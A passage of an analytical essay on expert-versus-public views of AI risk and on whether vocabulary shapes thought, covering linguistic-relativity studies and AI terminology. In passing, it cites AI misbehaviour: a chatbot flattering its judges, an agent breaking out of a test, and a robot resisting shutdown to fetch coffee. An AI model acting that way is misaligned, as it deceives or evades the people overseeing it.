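Some recent work tries to connect the two sets of concerns. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights build up until society collapses. In that scenario, the harms that ethics researchers study lead to the catastrophe that safety researchers fear. Jedlička objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, when people would probably organise and resist.

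### How specialists differ from the public

Specialists are usually more hopeful about AI than the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* summarises a 2024 Pew survey of more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 authors of AI papers. The specialists were much more optimistic about AI's effect on medicine, education and the economy.

The German team that compared Chinese and German participants looked more closely at where this difference comes from. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to rate 71 statements about AI in the same way.

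| Average rating, from −100 to +100 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| How likely it is | +25 | +13 |
| Risk to the person answering | +19 | +35 |
| Benefit | +15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how people combine risk and benefit into an overall judgement:

experts: value = −10 + 0.62 × benefit − 0.20 × risk

public: value = −4 + 0.70 × benefit − 0.36 × risk

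The public gives risk nearly twice the weight that experts do. Brauner and colleagues treat this as an important part of the divide, but it explains almost none of the difference in average value. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' formula gives −20, the same as the public's own formula. The experts are more positive because they expect more benefit and less danger from the same developments, so on this evidence the two groups mostly disagree about what AI will do to people's lives.

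Experts and the public disagreed strongly about how likely catastrophe is. On the likelihood scale, "AI destroys humanity" averaged −76 among experts and −20 among the public, and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" averaged −24 among experts and +18 among the public. These figures are rough because only about 25 experts rated each statement. The public rated the overall value of AI destroying humanity at −43 on average, far from the worst possible score, so some people must have answered carelessly or not taken the statement seriously. Careless answers pull averages towards zero, which may partly explain why the public's ratings varied less from topic to topic than the experts' did. Brauner and colleagues attribute that difference to the experts' more nuanced views.

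The direction of the gap also depends on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. People who worry more about AI in general can still underestimate a specific accident, perhaps because they don't know how many power grids, hospitals and weapons may come to depend on AI.

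AI practitioners and the public may disagree because their interests differ, as well as their knowledge. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 76 people who research or build AI and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. In the survey, 31% of the practitioners and 4% of the public thought companies should be able to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Knowing how a model works doesn't settle that question, and practitioners gain more from easy access to data. Even so, 46% of the practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 83% of the public.

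Loakman and Lin recruited volunteers for both samples through university email lists, social media and websites such as Reddit, so the percentages don't represent either population. About 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI, and their views did not differ significantly from those of the rest of the group. General technical knowledge evidently didn't bring people close to the practitioners' view, though with about 64 people in technology, the study could have missed a modest difference.

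Specialists often blame public fears on misunderstanding. In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports a similar complaint from interviews in the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars in fields from computing to literature. The scholars described two dominant hopeful stories, in which AI solves every problem or is close to magic, and two dominant frightening ones, in which AI surpasses and rules humanity or threatens people's jobs and safety.

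All 25 scholars thought this polarisation unhelpful, and they blamed the media, science fiction and technology companies for it. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI, such as gardening, cooking and care for the elderly, and many thought the dramatic stories distracted people from what the technology could actually do. Chubb and colleagues did not measure how the public reacted, so the interviews show only what the scholars believed about the public. Hoes and Gilardi did measure reactions, and found little sign that people were distracted from immediate harms.

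## Does vocabulary limit what a community can conceive?

Some of the specialists in Field's survey didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" but had still reached the idea, since they expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation. Even so, people who use the vocabulary of AI risk often suspect that people who don't use it can't see the danger.

That suspicion could rest on any of three claims, and the evidence for each is very different. The necessity claim is that a thought is impossible without a word for it. The help claim is that a word makes a thought easier to have, remember and share. The fit claim, the weakest, is that a community can have every thought in any vocabulary, but its usual words make some arguments sound natural and others odd.

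### Whorf and the empty drums

Linguistic relativity became famous largely through Benjamin Lee Whorf, an American who studied indigenous languages while working as a fire-prevention inspector for an insurance company. In one of his examples, workers took care around full petrol drums but smoked near "empty" ones, which were more dangerous because they held explosive vapour. Whorf thought the word "empty" had led them to assume there was no danger.

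Whorf's example is relevant to AI because it is about misjudging a risk. It supports at most the help claim or the fit claim, since Whorf could explain the danger in one English sentence. The workers may also not have known about the vapour, in which case a different word would have made no difference.

Whorf went further with Hopi, a language of Arizona, saying it had no words or grammatical forms that refer directly to time. The linguist Ekkehart Malotki later published a long book documenting Hopi expressions for time. Scholars dispute how far Whorf believed the necessity claim. *A Study on the Sufficient Conditional and the Necessary Conditional* notes that he never separated a strong version of his thesis from a weak one and favoured each at different times.

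Few researchers defend the necessity claim today. Boroditsky (2001), in *Does Language Shape Thought?*, wrote that the field had long abandoned it, partly because research found that the Dani of New Guinea, who had only two words for colours, learned the English colour categories with little trouble.

### Two Russian blues

Researchers most often test this question with colour because the spectrum is continuous and languages divide it in different places. Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones.

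Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, showed people three blue squares and asked which of the bottom two matched the top one. When the shades were close, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds if the two bottom squares had different Russian names and 1,288 if they shared one. English speakers showed no such advantage, and the Russian speakers lost theirs when they had to silently rehearse a string of digits, which occupies verbal processing. Holding a visual pattern in memory did not remove the advantage. It therefore seemed to come from using the words during the task, not from a permanent change in the Russian speakers' eyesight.

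Even taken at face value, the result counts against the necessity claim, because the English speakers, who lack the two words, picked the right square about 96% of the time. The 124-millisecond advantage may also come partly from carelessness, since the Russian speakers made more errors on the same close shades when the names differed (87% correct versus 93%).

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the task with 40 trials for each pair of colours instead of the earlier study's four. In their first experiment, with 17 Russian speakers and 18 comparison participants, neither group was faster at telling colours apart across the boundary between the two blues. Most of those Russian speakers had grown up bilingual in the Baltic states, so the researchers ran a preregistered second experiment in Moscow.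 Participants there were faster across the boundary between light blue and green, but still not across the one between the two blues.

Martinovic and colleagues suggest that the 2007 result came from the lightness of the blues. Dark blues are harder to tell apart on a light background, and people who respond slowly show larger differences in speed between easy and hard pairs, so the slower Russian group would have lost more time on the dark blues. This plausibly explains the speed advantage, but it doesn't obviously explain why silently rehearsing digits removed it, and the 2020 study did not test interference. The Russian speakers did switch from one colour name to the other more sharply than the comparison group, so the words affected how people sorted colours, even if they didn't affect how fast people saw them.

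Words help more reliably when people have to remember a colour. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* reviews studies in which English speakers and speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, briefly saw a colour and then had to pick it out from a pair. Each group did better when its own language gave the two colours different names. Someone who remembers the word "green" as well as the shade can use either memory to choose the right colour.

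Kapelle and Flecken (2025), in *Perceiving colour through a language lens*, reviewed 72 experimental papers on language and colour and found that designs vary so much that their results are hard to compare. Effects appear in some tasks but not others, and keeping people busy with a verbal task sometimes sharpens their sorting of colours instead of blurring it. Results on grammatical gender also depend on the task. *Feminine fox, not so feminine box* (2025) reports fairly reliable effects on how people think of animals, but much weaker ones for inanimate objects, mostly when the task asked openly about gender.

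### Counting without numbers

The strongest evidence for the necessity claim comes from the Pirahã, a few hundred people in the Brazilian Amazon whose language has no exact number words. The psychologist Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that Pirahã adults asked to lay out as many objects as he showed them did well with two or three, but became less accurate as the number grew.

Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues repeated and extended the work in 2008. They found that Pirahã speakers used the word linguists had translated as "one" for up to six objects when they started from a larger pile, so it meant something like "few". Participants could match a visible row of up to ten objects one by one, which requires understanding that two quantities are the same. They made errors when they had to remember the quantity, for example after the researchers dropped nuts into a can one at a time.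 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later found errors even in the simple matching task, and suggested that Frank's participants had done better because some had been taught number words.

Frank and his colleagues also made English speakers repeat speech while they did these tasks, which kept them from using number words. The English speakers then fell back on rough estimates, like people who have no number words. Number words therefore seem to be a tool for holding an exact quantity in mind.

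This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that a thought can depend on a word, but it would be a mistake to apply the result directly to AI risk. Children practise number words as a system for years, whereas a person can grasp "instrumental convergence" from one story about a robot that resists shutdown because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. The Pirahã findings may apply better to p(doom), since someone without practice in probabilities may struggle to hold the difference between 1% and 5% in mind, whatever they think of AI.

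### Is the past up or left?

English speakers mostly talk about time as horizontal, with good times ahead and hardship behind. Mandarin speakers do this too, but they also call earlier events "up" and later ones "down". Boroditsky showed 26 English speakers and 20 Mandarin speakers at Stanford pictures of objects arranged in a row or a column, then gave them statements in English such as "March comes earlier than April". Mandarin speakers confirmed the statements faster after seeing a column, and English speakers after seeing a row.

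In a further experiment, she taught English speakers to talk about time vertically, and they then showed the same bias as the Mandarin speakers. This is good evidence that the wording can cause the bias, because the participants were not Chinese and differed only in what they had practised. But the effect can't be very deep if a little training can reproduce what a lifetime of Mandarin does.

Other laboratories then failed to replicate the effect. January and Kako (2007), in *Re-evaluating evidence for linguistic relativity*, reported six unsuccessful attempts, and Chen (2007), in *Do Chinese and English speakers think about time differently?*, reported another. Boroditsky, Fuhrman and McCormick (2011), in *Do English and Mandarin speakers think about time differently?*, acknowledged that the method had given inconsistent results, including in their own laboratory. They attributed this to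 its design, in which the pictures ran from left to right while the questions used "ahead" and "behind".

Their new task used no sentences about time. People saw two photographs, such as the actor Woody Allen at different ages, and pressed one of two keys to say whether the second showed an earlier or a later moment. The keys were side by side for some people and one above the other for the rest. The study had 181 participants, and these are the average response times in milliseconds.

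| Position of the "earlier" key | English speakers | Mandarin speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,108 | 1,450 |
| Right | 1,396 | 1,682 |
| Top | 1,362 | 1,475 |
| Bottom | 1,345 | 1,645 |

Both groups were faster with "earlier" on the left, but only Mandarin speakers were clearly faster with it on top. The researchers excluded Mandarin speakers who read vertical text, which makes writing habits a less likely cause. Other cultural differences could still explain the result, and it doesn't validate the experiment that failed. Chen and O'Seaghdha (2013), in *Do Mandarin and English speakers think about time differently?*, list three published failures to repeat the original and treat the whole claim as open to question.

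Even if the difference is real, it amounts to a fraction of a second, and English speakers can still understand a calendar that runs downwards.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The fit claim matters most to campaigners, and its best-known test concerned crime policy. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting it, but both versions gave the same statistics. More than 70% of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with about 55% of those who read about a virus, who were more likely to suggest social reform. When asked what had influenced them, hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

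The linguist Gerard Steen and two colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in 2014. They added a version with no metaphor and asked people for their preferences before and after reading. In four experiments the metaphor made no difference, though reading any version of the report moved people towards enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied a year later with new experiments. They argued that American opinion on crime had shifted since the original study, so the old list of solutions no longer divided people in the same way, and that the metaphors still had an effect once they updated the options to reflect that shift.

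The reply is reasonable, but it shows how fragile the effect is. A metaphor that sways people only when the answer options suit the year of the study can't strongly constrain what a society thinks. The experiments with AI texts point the same way, since Hou and colleagues found that humanlike wording hardly moved opinion, at least after one reading.

### Can anyone describe an unthinkable thought?

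Philosophers have debated another form of the necessity claim. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that rival scientific theories can be incommensurable, meaning that no neutral language exists for stating and comparing them. Before Copernicus, "planet" included the sun and excluded the earth. Followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus therefore used the same word for different classifications, and each side could find the other's statements about planets absurd.

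In his 1974 paper *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that Whorf explained Hopi thought in English while trying to show that it could not be matched to English. Kuhn similarly used the language of scientists after a revolution to describe what the world was like for scientists before it. Davidson argued that if we can say how another scheme differs from ours, we have translated it well enough to understand the difference. If we could make no sense of the sounds some people made, we would have no grounds for thinking they expressed concepts.

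Davidson also argued that interpreting anyone requires assuming that they agree with us about most ordinary things. We can identify a disagreement about planets only because both sides agree about lights in the sky, nights and seasons.

The argument is effective against the idea of a total gap between communities, but much less so against partial gaps. Kuhn later answered that learning a language is different from translating it. A historian can learn to use "planet" as Ptolemy did even though no modern word means the same, just as an adult can learn a game that has no equivalent at home. Understanding is then possible but takes work, which most people will not do for an idea they have no reason to care about.

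If a safety researcher can explain in plain English an idea that outsiders supposedly cannot conceive, then by Davidson's argument the outsiders can conceive it. Kuhn's point explains why the two sides may still misunderstand each other. A researcher who says that a system "wants" something may mean only that it reliably steers towards an outcome, while a listener may hear a claim about feelings and reject it.

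### When nobody has a name for it

The philosopher Miranda Fricker makes the most persuasive case for the help claim. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) she retells the story of Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s and said that a professor there repeatedly groped her. The strain made her ill, and she left. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could not find a way to explain why she had left, so she cited personal reasons. The authorities turned her down. In 1975 a group of women at Cornell who were preparing to speak out about such experiences realised that they all had similar stories. They needed a name for it, and settled on "sexual harassment".

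Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for the disadvantage people suffer because their society lacks the shared concepts to make sense of their experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, employers could dismiss each incident as flirting or a misunderstanding. Once the incidents had a common name, women could count them, compare them and take them to court.

Wood's case is evidence against the necessity claim, since she knew that something was wrong and gave up her job over it. The philosopher Rebecca Mason has objected that women like Wood understood their treatment better than Fricker allows, and that the people with power over them were the ones who didn't understand it. On either reading, the lack of a name did the most harm when someone had to convince a stranger.

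Something similar could happen with AI. Most people see three unrelated glitches when an agent goes to the wrong place for a coin in a test, a chatbot flatters its judges and another agent breaks out of a test. A reader who knows the word "misalignment" can see one kind of failure. But harassed women recognised their own experience in the new term, while few people have had an experience that "misalignment" would explain. A name can also group things that don't belong together, and critics of the safety researchers would say that "misalignment" does.

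### Coining words on purpose

Some communities that discuss AI risk deliberately invent terms, and Duncan Sabien's *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists* (2023) defends the practice. Sabien wrote it for LessWrong, a forum of self-described rationalists where much of the early debate about AI catastrophe took place.

Sabien argues that people who notice a new distinction naturally name it, and that others who learn the name often become able to make the distinction, though this may take practice. Members of a group can therefore share their discoveries. If three people each find a new concept and teach it to the other two, everyone has three concepts with much less effort than finding all three alone. Sabien concludes that a community will lose any distinctions it doesn't keep in its language.

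The main example is Nonviolent Communication, a method whose users describe what they saw and how it hurt instead of making accusations such as "You betrayed me." After four or five hours of practice, Sabien began to feel that the accusation was slightly untrue as well as forbidden. Sabien also quotes Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event, who prefers "my model of Alice wants chocolate" to "I think Alice wants chocolate" because it keeps Alice separate from his beliefs about her. Soares concedes that bystanders may pick up the phrase without the way of thinking behind it.

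This evidence is introspective. Anyone who spends hours avoiding a sentence will probably come to feel uneasy about it, even if it is true, so the unease doesn't show that the new language is more accurate. Members of a political movement or a religious sect could report the same experience.

Sabien expects readers to object that people have room for only so many new words. He answers that terms take little effort to learn when they fit a distinction someone already makes, that people soon forget useless ones, and that resentment comes from having terms forced on them. Commenters on the essay raised better objections. One pointed out that once a group adopts a term, everyone else must learn it or lose track of the conversation. The same commenter suspected, without data, that communities full of invented words are often unhealthy, perhaps because the words drive away potential critics.

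Another commenter worried that a new term makes it harder to see the subject afresh. After learning someone else's category for how people misjudge their own preferences, this reader would find it hard to think about preferences without it. A third person said that for about a month they could think about curiosity only in the terms of one forum post. If these reports are typical, coining a word makes one line of thought easier to follow and others harder. Someone who learns to think about AI through "alignment" may find it natural to ask whether a system has the right goals, and less natural to ask who owns it.

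### What jargon costs outsiders

Experiments support the commenters' concern about newcomers. In a 2020 study, Hillary Shulman, Graham Dixon and colleagues had about 650 American adults read short paragraphs on self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D printing of body parts, written either with many specialist terms or with the same content in everyday words. People who read the specialist terms were less interested in science afterwards and more likely to think it wasn't for them. Letting them see definitions did not help, so the effect did not come only from failing to understand the terms.

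In an earlier experiment, the same researchers found that jargon made readers resist the message more and see the technology it described as riskier. Readers may distrust a surgical robot when a text about it is hard to follow, but this doesn't mean that jargon would help a campaigner warn people about a technology, because readers who find the warning hard to follow may distrust the warning instead.

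Jargon also affects which group a speaker seems to belong to. One reader of Sabien's essay recalled thinking, as a newcomer to LessWrong, "that I simply wasn't smart enough" to follow, and then feeling at home once the vocabulary was familiar. The same vocabulary makes outsiders feel that they don't belong. On Kahan's account of identity-protective cognition, this gives them a reason to reject the argument, since accepting it would mean siding with strangers.

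### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, which in English usually means freedom from accidents, and security, which usually means protection from attackers. The phrase *rengong zhineng anquan* (AI *anquan*) can therefore refer to preventing an AI system from pursuing the wrong goal, stopping hackers from stealing it, or keeping its output politically acceptable. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024, has *anquan* in its Chinese title and covers all three kinds of danger.

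Chinese speakers easily tell the two ideas apart by adding a few words, as English speakers do with "blue", which we would not expect if the necessity claim were true. The fit claim is more plausible. If the usual word for AI safety also refers to the work of the police and the censors, a Chinese reader may find it natural for the state to be in charge of AI safety, and an American reading a translation may mistake a paper on censorship for one on loss of control.

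There is little sign that having one word for safety and security keeps Chinese people from worrying about misaligned AI. Corvino and Li's students ranked it last among causes of extinction, but so had American adults, whose language has a separate word for each. German also has one word for both, *Sicherheit*, yet the Germans in the study by Brauner and colleagues took a much gloomier view of AI than the Chinese participants, so something else must explain most of the difference.

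Translation causes more trouble for negotiators and survey researchers, who need to know that both sides are answering the same question. Corvino and Li found no natural Chinese phrase for "transformative AI". Their students could surely have understood the term if someone had explained it, but a questionnaire rarely has room for an explanation.

### Renaming by government

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

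If the fit claim is right, the word "security" should make threats from human enemies sound like the institute's business and accidental loss of control sound out of place. The institute's staff still paid attention to that second risk, and a few months after the renaming the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The name changed along with the institute's remit and the political mood, so even if British attitudes had changed afterwards, nobody could have said how much the word contributed. The name probably matters more to the ministers and companies that deal with the institute than to specialists who already have the concepts.

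The United States went further on 29 September 2026 with the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents, though they need not change old ones. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reports that the aim was to shift increasingly negative views of AI. The order's stated reason is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

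Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* explains that the order keeps AI's existing legal definition for now. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so a film recommendation system counts as a Super Intelligence. The president's science adviser must recommend whether Congress should change the definition.

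Outside the government, "superintelligence" still usually means a system beyond human ability, but in speech it sounds the same as the official term. When Senator Sanders calls for a ban on superintelligence, a listener who has picked up the official usage could think he wants to ban chatbots. This is an unusually direct test of Sabien's warning that a distinction disappears when the language stops marking it.

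So far the distinction between AI and superintelligence has survived. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found the old and new terms mixed on government websites more than two months after the rebrand. The State Department called one project its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times on the same page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models close to real superintelligence. People on both sides of the dispute evidently know which concept they mean.

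The new name might not reassure the public either. Giella reports that Trump said the technology "might be too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it. A word that suggests boundless ability could make AI sound more promising, more dangerous, or both. Pollsters could quickly test this by asking a random half of a sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "super intelligence" in otherwise identical questions. They could also compare how Republicans and Democrats react, since using the new term has become a mark of loyalty to Trump, who called those who keep saying "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

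### An experiment on a single concept

None of this evidence shows whether learning a term makes people more likely to think of a danger from AI later, when nobody has brought it up. Researchers could test this by choosing a concept that few members of the public know, such as instrumental convergence, and randomly dividing people into three groups. The first two would read the same explanation and examples, but only one of them would learn the name and practise using it. The third would read something unrelated of the same length.

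Four to six weeks later, all participants would take a survey with a different title that mentioned neither the concept nor the earlier lesson. It would include an open question, such as what could go wrong if companies built AI systems far more capable than people. Coders who did not know what each participant had read would mark whether the answer included the idea that a system might protect itself or seek power to reach its goal. They would have to count the idea however it was worded, because people who had learned its name would otherwise score higher just by repeating it.

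Only after the open question would the survey ask people to explain the idea, rate several arguments about AI and estimate the risk.

| Result weeks later | What it would support |
|---|---|
| People who read the explanation without the name can't explain the idea, and people who learned the name can | The necessity claim |
| People who learned the name raise the danger more often than those who read the same explanation without it | The help claim |
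| Both raise it equally often, but those who learned the name find arguments that rely on the idea more convincing | The fit claim |
| Both raise it equally often, and more often than people who read the unrelated text | Explaining the idea matters, and naming it doesn't |
| All three groups raise it equally often | One lesson is too little to last |

The study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of people who read the unnamed explanation raise the danger and the name lifts this to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold, the number needed in each group is roughly

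7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680.

If half the participants did not return for the second survey, the researchers would need to recruit about 4,100 people across the three groups. They should also check whether the group that learned the name dropped out more often because the word annoyed them.

Even that design would test individuals, whereas Sabien and Fricker are mainly interested in what happens when a group shares a term. Researchers could test this by assigning whole university classes to a condition, so that students could use the word with each other. Because classmates resemble one another, each extra student adds less information. With 30 students per class and a modest correlation of 0.05 between classmates, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45, to about 56 classes per condition.

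Running the experiment in both Mandarin and English would help separate the effect of vocabulary from that of national opinion, provided researchers wrote the lesson from scratch in each language and tested that people understood it equally well. If the name worked in both languages, its effect could not depend on English or on an American audience's long exposure to warnings. A result in only one language would be harder to interpret, because the translated name might be clumsier.
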